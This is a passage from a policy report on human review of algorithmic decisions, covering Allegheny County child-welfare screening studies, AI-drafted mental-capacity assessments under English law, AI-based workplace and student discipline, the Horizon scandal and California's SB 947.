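Another weakness of the study is that the fault did not affect families at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's details how wrong its score would be. Calls about families whose records were missing from the calculation may have been more alarming, so workers could have reacted to the call without noticing anything odd about the score. Most errors were also small, with only about 10% of scores wrong by more than five points. The study is strong evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence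 that they can detect any error a tool might make.

### Whether experience makes a difference

New staff may rely more on a tool because they have never done the job without it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who started before the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff.

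Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 points for senior ones, after allowing for the details of the report. Senior screeners recommended more investigations at every score, possibly because supervisors gave them cases that were more worrying in ways the data did not record.

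Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners, but this did not make them noticeably worse at dealing with wrong scores. When the score was too low and the default did not apply, senior screeners were 13.8 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct, compared with 14.8 points for junior screeners. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers had no good measure of which children were in danger, so they could not say which group made better decisions.

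Organisations should therefore be cautious about relying on experienced reviewers to catch errors. Experience may affect how much weight reviewers give a score without making them better at telling when it is wrong. The difference between the groups could also grow as fewer staff remember working without the tool, but three years of data cannot show that.

### Why studies of racial disparity reach different conclusions

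More than half of the reports to Allegheny County involve a Black child, although Black people make up 13.5% of the population. Researchers have therefore asked whether the tool widens or narrows the difference in how often the county investigates Black and white children.

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They originally reported that the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the automated policy and 9 when workers decided. In the corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used, the automated policy would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 18 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7 points.

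Some of the difference between the gaps may arise because the automated policy would have investigated more children. From the corrected figures, it would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children together, while workers investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant and found a gap of 15 points under automation and 9 with workers. Workers still appear to narrow the gap, but by less than the earlier comparison suggests.

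Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool itself with narrowing the gap between Black and white children. They compared records from before and after its introduction, covering 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the county investigated reports about Black children at a rate 11 percentage points higher than reports about white children. That gap fell by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. The gap in the share of children removed from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or almost half.

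| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap with workers and the tool | Gap under the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 points | 3.3 points lower than before | Not estimated |

The 18-point gap is what would occur if the county removed the workers, whereas the 3.3-point fall occurred when the county gave them a tool. A score can have a larger racial gap than the workers' decisions and still help the workers narrow the gap in their own decisions.

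The default to investigate probably explains part of this. Before 2016, the county was 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same risk score. If a default makes staff investigate most high-scoring families of both races, the rate for white children rises more because it started lower. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slightly sharper rise for white children in this group, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed mainly among high-risk reports. They also found less variation between workers after the tool arrived.

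This does not explain why the studies disagree about what changed between the first two columns of the table. Stapleton and colleagues' figures imply a fall of less than one point, and Fogliato and colleagues found no real change. Both studies covered a shorter period than Rittenhouse and colleagues' did, and the Fogliato data ended in 2017, while the fault was still affecting scores. Some studies also counted children, while others counted reports, which might cover several children. Small choices can matter. In Cheng and colleagues' original data, investigations appeared to rise by about 10 points after the tool arrived, but in the corrected data they barely changed.

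Statistical adjustments can also change the measured racial gap. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, after the county repaired the fault, it was 5.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score. When they adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the type of allegation, the difference fell to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. But if teachers or neighbours are quicker to report certain problems in Black families, this adjustment hides some of the unfairness.

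A smaller gap does not by itself show that decisions have improved, because a county could achieve it by ignoring children who need help. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also counted mistakes, using later removals to identify them. Missed cases and needless investigations both fell for Black and white children. However, the same system decides on removals, and Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. The results still deserve weight because the study compares actual practice before and after the change, whereas the county never adopted the automated policy.

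Grimon and Mills found a related pattern in their Colorado trial, where teams without the score investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after adjusting for risk. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no clear increase in harm. Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it supports the idea that a score can help correct some human decisions while people correct some of its recommendations.

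### What happened to predictive models in English councils

English councils have also tried to predict harm to children, with discouraging results. The models from What Works for Children's Social Care missed most of the children at risk. Hackney Council in London ended its trial of a commercial early-warning system in 2019, saying it had not delivered the expected benefits.

It is hard to say how much worse these models were than the American ones, because researchers reported different measures. A common American measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a child who later enters foster care than to one who does not. Guessing would give 50%. Grimon and Mills report 72% for the Allegheny tool and 76% for the Colorado one. A model with results like these can still produce many false alarms.

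The amount of data may be one reason for the difference. The Colorado developers trained their model on about 500,000 records of reported children from several counties. A single English council has far fewer cases to train a model on, and fewer still with the most serious outcomes. Pooling data from many councils might help, but a model would have to account for differences in how councils record and respond to harm.

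The American results are therefore a poor reason to expect similar tools to work in England. They also do not show how English social workers would respond to a wrong score. The Allegheny screeners had a particular set of records and a supervisor who checked every decision. A council that bought only the software would not reproduce those conditions.

### What reviewers knew that the score did not

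The Allegheny screeners had two sources that did not depend on the tool's calculation: the caller's account, which could describe a child's condition that day, and the county's databases, where the family's history was still correct. When the fault turned a parent's past reports into a zero, a screener who opened the record could still see them.

Child welfare workers could also judge which parts of a family's history still mattered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a shorter account by one of the researchers, describes a report about a one-year-old. A relative said the house was filthy, the parents were using cocaine and the child had been alone. An earlier visitor had found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and a father in work, but the father had said he was using drugs again. The tool rated the family high risk,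 and the worker decided to investigate.

In this case the worker and the tool agreed, but the worker could explain her reasons. She had looked at the criminal and medical records only for signs of drug use, and said that a prison sentence from ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. The father's recent admission was much more relevant. A score that combines hundreds of facts does not show whether it is high because of events from last week or the previous decade.

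Many workers believed the tool gave too high a score to families who had a lot of contact with public services. "If you're poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher," one told the researchers. Most said they were not trying to reduce the racial gap. They thought it narrowed because they used the records to understand a family's situation, while the tool appeared to count each contact against the family.

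But reviewers were unaware of the fault, and the tool did not explain its scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, call screeners never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, whether or not the county investigated. A screener could therefore be sure that the tool overstated the risk in poor families without finding out how often she was right. Kawakami and colleagues also found that pressure from the organisation affected how much workers relied on the tool, so even a reviewer with good reasons to override it might hesitate.

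De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the lack of explanation may have helped in one respect. If the screen had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have spotted the false zeros, but they might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

Junior screeners corrected wrong scores about as well as senior ones, which suggests that access to the call and the records mattered more than long experience. A council could easily remove that access unintentionally, for example by showing reviewers only an AI summary of the call and a score. A reviewer would then have no independent way to discover that either is wrong.

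## Mental-capacity assessments

A capacity assessor in England or Wales normally talks to the person being assessed, whereas a child-protection screener in Allegheny County has to judge a family from a phone call and a database. That conversation is the assessor's main evidence, so if an AI summary omits or distorts part of it, everyone who later relies on the assessment may be misled.

Suppose Mrs Allen is in hospital after a fall, six months after the home visit, and doctors have now diagnosed dementia. Staff on the ward want her to move to a care home, and she refuses. A social worker assesses whether Mrs Allen can make this decision for herself, then gives the recording and the hospital notes to a tool, which drafts this:

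> Mrs Allen has dementia and a history of confusion about money. She could not recall the discussion and does not appreciate the risk of falling. She lacks capacity to decide where to live.

It reads like a competent assessment, but hardly any of it would justify the last sentence under the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

### The test in England and Wales

The Act presumes that a person has capacity, so anyone who thinks Mrs Allen lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. A diagnosis is not enough, because section 2 rules out a finding based merely on someone's age, appearance, condition or behaviour. The draft opens with her dementia, which may lead a reader to treat everything after it as a symptom. Software that searches records could help if it also looked for signs of ability, such as a note that she manages her own tablets.

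Nobody may treat Mrs Allen as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. At the first meeting she gave odd answers. The social worker found that her hearing aid battery was flat, and returned the next morning with a new battery and photographs of the care home. The draft mentions none of this, so a later reader can't tell whether Mrs Allen had proper help or whether any wrong answers came from the first meeting.

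Such failures of communication are among the most common reasons for finding that a patient lacks capacity, according to research cited in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023). Doctors also tend to overestimate how well patients understand health information. AI could help by turning a care home's brochure into a page of plain English, or by translating it. This is probably the safest use of AI in an assessment, because the tool helps Mrs Allen to decide and is not used to assess whether she can. The social worker would still have to check that the page was accurate.

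Capacity also relates to a particular decision at a particular time. "A history of confusion about money" comes from an inference the tool made six months ago, after one muddle at a cash machine. Even if the inference was right, it concerned a different decision. A search tool could find old assessments quickly and show the date and decision beside each one. But if it merges them into a profile that reads "lacks capacity", it removes the two facts that show whether an old assessment is still relevant.

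Under section 3, a person can make a decision only if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision.

The information Mrs Allen has to understand includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of moving, of going home and of not deciding. AI could draft a list of points for the social worker to explain, but a standard list might leave out something that matters to her, such as whether she can take her cat. It would also be unfair to conclude that she does not understand a risk that nobody has explained to her.

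She only has to retain the information long enough to decide. On the recording, she still knew after 20 minutes that the care home had staff at night and that her flat would not. The tool copied "could not recall the discussion" from the next day's ward notes. The statement is true, but it does not show that she was unable to decide on the day. A timestamped transcript would be better evidence on this point than the social worker's memory.

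Whether a person can use or weigh information is often the hardest part to judge. Mrs Allen told the social worker, "I know I might go over again. I'd rather go over in my own kitchen than sit in there waiting to die." She knows the risk and has given a reason for taking it. The Act does not allow anyone to treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. The tool replaced her words with "does not appreciate the risk of falling", and a manager who reads only the draft cannot tell that this is wrong.

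A full transcript can also make someone seem to have capacity they lack, because some people explain a risk well in an interview but cannot act on that knowledge. Legal 500's *Local Authority View* (2026) takes this point from a Court of Protection case about capacity to engage in sexual relations, and advises social workers to look at how someone functions in everyday situations. If Mrs Allen promises to use her walking frame but nurses keep finding it on the other side of the ward, the assessor needs to ask her about it.

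A person can communicate a decision by any means, including a nod or a squeeze of the hand, and speech software or picture cards may help. But an audio recording will miss a nod, and transcription tools can work poorly for people with speech impediments, so a gap in the transcript is not evidence that the person could not answer.

Finally, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain must be the cause of the inability. Northern Ireland's law is materially the same, and the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) describes the order of its questions. The assessor first asks whether the person can decide, and only if they cannot, whether an impairment is the cause. The tool's draft starts with dementia and works towards the inability. AI could help by listing other possible causes, such as a poor explanation of the choice or pressure from her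 son. But if a form has a box marked "impairment", a tool may enter "dementia" without showing that it explains anything Mrs Allen could not do.

On this evidence, she probably has capacity and can go home. If the social worker had approved the draft, other people would have made the decision for her and weighed her refusal as one factor in her best interests.

Clinicians in the United States commonly use a similar model, developed by Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso. It covers four abilities: understanding information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about it and expressing a choice. The Act for England and Wales treats appreciation as part of understanding and weighing, and it tests retention separately. The American model does not itself require a causal link to an impairment. MacIntyre and colleagues also describe a sliding scale, on which the threshold for capacity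 varies with the decision, whereas the Act sets one standard of proof for every decision. A tool trained mainly on American material could therefore produce a well-written assessment that applies the wrong test.

### The case for AI help and the objections to it

MacIntyre and colleagues, four American psychiatrists, argue that AI could soon help with capacity assessments, but not replace the assessor. They point out that human assessors are inconsistent. Many doctors have no formal training in assessing capacity, their own values affect their conclusions, and there is no agreed standard for checking who is right. An AI tool would therefore have to meet a lower threshold than in a task such as reading chest X-rays.

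They think AI is most promising for screening. Before a psychiatrist visits, AI could analyse the records and the request, and alert the psychiatrist if an assessment had made no difference in most similar cases because the patient had capacity or wanted what their advance directive already provided for. The psychiatrist could then ask the ward whether the assessment was necessary. An assessment can damage a patient's trust in the people treating them, and the paper cites evidence that racial minorities undergo a disproportionate number of unnecessary ones. AI might also identify why a patient is struggling, or suggest questions for the assessor to ask.

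As with other tools that look for rare cases, the proposed screening could give warnings that are right about most patients but still stop an assessment that one patient badly needed. MacIntyre and colleagues also suggest that AI could pick out patients who clearly have or clearly lack capacity, leaving the medical team to make only "limited efforts" to confirm the prediction. Automation bias makes this risky, especially for patients predicted to lack capacity. If the AI predicts that Mrs Allen clearly lacks capacity, this encourages staff to start from the opposite of the legal presumption and check less carefully. A prediction that she has capacity agrees with that presumption, although it could leave her without protection if it is wrong.

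The paper itself raises several objections. If doctors question the capacity of Black patients more often, a model trained on their records may learn to do the same, and its users may be unable to see why it reached a conclusion. Patients may not want AI involved, and the authors knew of no established way to obtain informed consent to it. They also regard the assessment as part of care, because a good conversation can help the patient understand the choice and feel respected. Software that shortens the conversation could remove some of that benefit even if its conclusion is correct.

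The paper is less certain about what should happen when a doctor disagrees with the tool. It argues that overruling a model that is consistently more accurate than doctors could harm patients. But showing that a model is more accurate requires a reliable way to tell who has capacity, and the paper says that no such standard exists. Researchers could compare the model with a panel of experienced assessors, although the model might then learn the panel's shared mistakes. Until someone solves this problem, a figure such as "90% accurate" mainly measures how often a tool agrees with particular people about who has capacity.

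There is little direct evidence. MacIntyre and colleagues did not test an AI system, and the closest result they cite is from a study of pain after surgery. Software that read facial expressions gave the correct score on a scale from 0 to 10 in 53% of cases, compared with 14.9% for nurses. Recognising pain in a face is very different from judging whether someone has weighed up the risks of going home. Their paper also dates from when GPT-4 was among the best models available. Current models are far more capable, but greater capability does not answer the objections about consent and responsibility, or provide the missing standard.

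### Whether to use AI transcription at all

A more immediate question for English councils is whether to record and transcribe these assessments. Lacey's August 2026 paper for the Social Care Institute for Excellence lists as unresolved whether AI transcription or summarisation belongs in capacity assessments, best-interests decisions, safeguarding or deprivation-of-liberty work, and what limits and review they would need. The paper draws on discussions with councils, suppliers and sector partners, and does not test what works.

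There is a good argument for transcription, because families often dispute capacity findings and contributors noted that fuller records could help to settle disputes about what people discussed. In Mrs Allen's case, the recording is the best evidence against the tool's draft. A social worker taking notes by hand might have left out her sentence about the kitchen. A council ban could also lead some staff to use their own tools secretly, a risk that contributors raised about withholding AI generally.

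On the other hand, a recorder may make an anxious person say less, and the assessor may then mistake that silence for a lack of understanding. A transcript also makes it tempting to ask for a summary, and contributors worried that summaries could shape a professional's judgement even when the professional remained formally accountable.

These arguments apply more strongly to summaries than to transcripts. Nearly all the damage in Mrs Allen's case came from the summary and the conclusion, while the transcript preserved what she said. A council could reasonably allow the transcript and require the assessor to write the reasoning herself. The assessor would save less time, but she would have to find Mrs Allen's reasons before rejecting them.

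Lacey also asks how staff should use AI when a person lacks the capacity to agree or object to it. Deciding whether to be recorded is simpler than deciding where to live, so Mrs Allen might be able to make the first decision even on a day when she could not make the second. The social worker should therefore explain the recording and ask her about it separately. Contributors still doubted that consent always means much when someone depends on the service asking for it. Councils wanted national guidance soon, even if it was provisional.

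### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

Until June 2026, a finding that someone lacked capacity to decide where to live often led to further legal safeguards. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, a person who lacked that capacity counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were content. Their care then needed legal authorisation, which they could challenge in court.

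On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*. Assessors across the UK must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff apply them, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects, and no single factor is decisive. The court also held that someone who lacks capacity to choose where to live may still give "valid consent" to confinement if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about this.

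The ruling does not change the capacity test. In its June 2026 *Mental Capacity Report*, 39 Essex Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, explains that anyone who restricts a person's liberty under the 2005 Act must still be able to show that the person cannot decide and that the restriction is necessary, proportionate and in their best interests. But fewer people will have a representative, legal aid without a means test or an independent assessment of their best interests. 39 Essex Chambers expects applications to fall significantly over time, although not to anywhere near the government's original estimate of 21,000.

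A wrong capacity finding may be harder to correct for people who fall outside the safeguards, because they do not get the separate capacity assessment included in the authorisation process. The loss of this check is limited, since councils were already closing about half of completed applications without any assessment, but it is still a reason to get the first assessment right.

The ruling also makes everyday notes more important. Suppose Mrs Allen's dementia gets worse, a careful assessment finds that she can no longer decide where to live, and she moves into a care home with a locked front door. She may well be deprived of her liberty if she asks every day to go home, but she may not be if she is happy there. An AI-written note that she was "settled and happy" could now help to remove the safeguards, whereas before June 2026 it would not have affected whether she was entitled to them.

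The government has warned against reading too much into compliance. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (15 June 2026) tells staff to ask "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" They should look at behaviour as well as words, speak to family and staff, and visit more than once if necessary. Sedation, fear of the consequences or a wish not to be a burden could keep someone quiet, and a summary of care notes might not reveal any of these.

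A case in Worcestershire shows how an assessor can miss an objection. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes a care-home resident, TW, who repeatedly objected to living there, but mainly to people from outside the home. A very experienced assessor who had been unable to meet her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The council's own social worker thought that, without meeting TW, the assessor might not have fully understood her situation, and the council took a neutral position in court. As far as the account shows, no AI was involved, but an AI summary of the home's daily notes could easily miss TW's objections too, because she mostly raised them with outsiders.

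In a case about a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean section, the judge would not treat her response to a doctor as a wish for the operation. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026), the judge could safely conclude only that she had not yet objected and that she understood very little of what the operation would involve. A summary that read "agrees to surgery" would have recorded her lack of objection as agreement.

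A person can also be content with a placement without consenting to it. Mills & Reeve's *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) reports on BM, a 16-year-old who regarded his placement as home and was clearly content there. The court was not satisfied that he understood the restrictions well enough to consent to them, but it found no deprivation of liberty because the arrangements as a whole did not amount to confinement. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) reports on an Oxfordshire case in which a young woman had "said lots of different things to different people at different times" about where she wanted to live. The judge drew no inference of consent and found that she was deprived of her liberty. A tool that combined her statements into one preference would have removed the conflict between them, which mattered to the decision.

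These decisions are not a settled guide. 39 Essex Chambers finds the Oxfordshire decision hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning, and noted in September 2026 that the government had not yet published its promised further guidance. The care minister, Alison McGovern, told a parliamentary committee that the guidance would follow in the autumn, according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response*. She warned practitioners against "superficial or rushed assessments" in the meantime.

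ADASS, the association of directors of adult social services, has told councils to stop using the *Cheshire West* test, and councils should check that their software has stopped using it too. A template from before June 2026 may still cover only supervision and freedom to leave, and a language model may repeat the old test because 12 years of legal writing treated it as correct. An assessor who learned the law during those years might not notice the error.

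## Disciplinary decisions about workers and students

Unlike a capacity assessor, who can go back and ask the person again, a disciplinary investigator has to establish what happened in the past, and a computer record may be the main evidence. Such records are common. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated or algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

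### Where AI enters the process

In Great Britain, the public body Acas sets out the steps of a fair process in its Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures. The employer establishes the facts, tells the employee in writing what the allegation is, holds a meeting, decides, and offers an appeal. The employee may bring a companion to the meeting and should normally get copies of the written evidence beforehand. Where practicable, one person investigates and another runs the meeting. If an employer unreasonably ignores the Code, an employment tribunal can increase the employee's compensation by up to 25%.

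Suppose the night worker's care home asks staff to scan a badge at each resident's door every hour. One night the system records no scans between 2 and 4 am. AI could then contribute at every step of the disciplinary process.

| Step | What AI might produce | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | "No checks for two hours. Probable sleeping on duty." | The log shows missing scans, and sleep is an inference |
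| Investigation | A summary of interviews with him and a colleague | It leaves out that he was sitting with a frightened resident |
| Disclosure | A bundle of "relevant" documents | It omits the repair record for the badge reader |
| Hearing | Questions for the manager to ask | They all assume that he was asleep |
| Finding | A draft decision with reasons | It gives reasons for a conclusion the manager has not yet reached |
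| Sanction | "Dismissal, in line with similar cases" | The other workers had earlier warnings and he has none |
| Appeal | A summary of the case for a senior manager | It repeats whatever the first summary left out |

The Code separates the investigator from the person who runs the hearing so that somebody looks at the case afresh. Much of that benefit is lost if both of them read the same AI summary. The Code's advice on written evidence also needs interpretation. A sensible employer would give the night worker the scan log as well as the alert, because he needs the log to challenge the alert.

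British unfair-dismissal law makes the investigation especially important. Under the test in *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the employer must genuinely believe that the night worker slept, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, but does not have to prove it. A tribunal could therefore uphold a dismissal based on a false alert, provided the employer investigated properly.

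### How an alert turns into proof

An alert about missing scans is a good reason to ask the night worker what happened, but much weaker proof that he slept, because a broken reader or a long visit to one resident would leave the same gap in the log.

An alert that a night worker was asleep can come to be treated as proof without anyone deciding that it should be. The investigator puts it at the top of her report because it started the case. When the worker says he was with a resident, she hears this as an excuse because she already has an explanation from the alert. The resident has dementia and can't confirm his account. She concludes that he "could not provide evidence" that he was awake, which leaves him having to disprove his employer's allegation.

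The hearing manager may also count the same evidence twice. If the investigation report relies on the alert and agrees with it, she may treat them as two reasons to believe the allegation when there is only one.

To challenge the alert, the night worker would need to know whether the reader was working, how often such alerts are wrong, and whether colleagues had gaps on the same night. If four other people's scans also stopped at 2 am, the reader probably failed. The employer can check this in a few minutes, but the worker can only learn it from the employer.

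### The Uber drivers and a "symbolic" human role

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers, some of them from the UK, who lost their work with Uber when it deactivated their accounts. Uber accused them of fraud, such as using software to manipulate its app.

Uber said that its software detected possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The district court had accepted this account in 2021, so the drivers lost at first.

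The Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the staff had done, but Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, or that they had talked to the drivers before deciding. The court concluded that the human role was not much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions under European data-protection law. It ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them, and was not persuaded that trade secrets justified withholding it. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not explained enough, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

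The ruling was about how Uber made its decisions and what it had to disclose, and it did not clear the drivers of fraud. Employers can learn from how little weight the court gave to the number of reviewers. Talking to the driver might have added more than a second reviewer did, for example by revealing that road closures or a faulty phone explained an odd pattern of trips.

### Students accused by AI-writing detectors

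An AI-writing detector estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. It looks for statistical patterns, such as unusually predictable word choices, and returns a percentage. Plagiarism software shows the passage a student appears to have copied, so a lecturer can compare it with the student's work. A detector's result is harder to check because there is no original to compare.

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Investigators had relied on an AI detector made by Turnitin, whose software universities also use to check for plagiarism. Turnitin warns universities not to use the detector's result as the only basis for action against a student.

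Students had to show that they had written their own work. The university asked some of them for handwritten notes, drafts and their internet search history. One nursing student waited about six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile, she was applying for graduate jobs with a transcript marked "results withheld".

The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including any in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. It called the total of 6,000 substantially overstated, and stopped using the detector in March 2025. The share of referrals dismissed is not the detector's error rate, because some referrals did not involve the detector, some guilty students may have had their cases dismissed, and some innocent students may have had no drafts to show.

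In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints, says in its good practice framework that the university must prove the allegation and that the student should not have to disprove it. A university can still ask about drafts, but the lack of them should not count as proof, because many people write in one document and save over it.

The evidence on false accusations has changed considerably since 2023. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language exam before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. The exam essays' simpler vocabulary may explain the difference, because it makes the text more predictable.

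That result is a poor guide to the best current products. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. The best commercial detector wrongly flagged almost no human passages of medium or greater length, but the open-source one wrongly flagged a large share. A panel therefore needs to know which detector the lecturer used and how long the text was. The researchers also knew who had written each passage. In a real case, a student may have written an essay and then used software to correct the grammar, and whether that is misconduct depends on the university's rules.

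Even a low error rate can produce many false flags when a detector checks thousands of papers. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had calculated that a 1% error rate, roughly what Turnitin claimed, would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022. If errors are independent, an honest student who submits 30 essays during a degree has a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, chance of at least one false flag. If the detector instead reacts to a student's normal style, most honest students will never be flagged and a few will be flagged repeatedly. A panel may then treat the second flag as confirmation of the first.

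### The Post Office and the computer that was presumed right

The Horizon scandal involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, used it to record sales, deposits and withdrawals. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

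Suppose a customer deposits £500 and a fault records the deposit twice. Horizon expects £1,000 but the till contains £500, so the subpostmaster appears to have lost or stolen the rest. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* points out that subpostmasters could not observe the effects of such bugs, so they had no evidence to challenge the system. Many have since said the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having problems.

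The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Including other prosecutors' cases, the total was around 1,000 people, as Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison and some took their own lives.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on its unreliable Horizon system as a certain loss, and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the public inquiry similarly found that senior managers should have known Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always ...". That finding comes from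 the first volume of the inquiry's report, which covers the human cost and compensation. The rest of the report was still outstanding when the chair published *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026.

By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that one such program, Capture, was also likely to be faulty. The Post Office was nevertheless objecting to appeals over Capture convictions in June 2026, as Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*.

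The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how the rules on computer evidence changed in England and Wales. From 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence can show that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

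The presumption has some practical justification, because prosecutors use computer evidence in large numbers of routine cases, such as driving offences, and proving that every device worked would slow those cases down. A minister said in May 2022 that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)). But a subpostmaster could rebut it only with records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

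The government changed its mind and asked for evidence between January and April 2025. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption increasingly unfit for its purpose, and that Stephen Mason, a former lawyer, wanted a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. In September 2026, the ministry was still promising a summary of the responses "in due course", so the presumption appears to remain in force.

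Any reform would probably cover only evidence that software generates, and leave out material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The ministry's examples of software that generates evidence include accounting systems and automated tools for detecting fraud or plagiarism. The distinction is also useful outside the courts, although AI blurs it. A recording of the night worker's interview is captured, while a summary of it is generated. An AI transcript falls somewhere in between, because the tool has to guess at unclear words.

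A new rule would not prevent everything that went wrong with Horizon, because, as the ministry cautioned, it would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding evidence (Legal Cheek, *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, 2025). The presumption that the computer is right also does not govern an employer's or university's own hearing. A manager who assumes that the badge reader worked does so out of habit, and she could check the repair record without any change in the law.

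### California's law on AI and dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it would be the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*).

SB 947 (GovBuddy, 2026) covers systems that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

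The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the system used. The law prohibits employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

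Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and legislators narrowed this one as it progressed. The table compares the final text with the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) described in June.

| | June 2026 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
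| Human review | An independent investigation | Corroboration, using the system's own data or other supporting information |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data | A description of the data |

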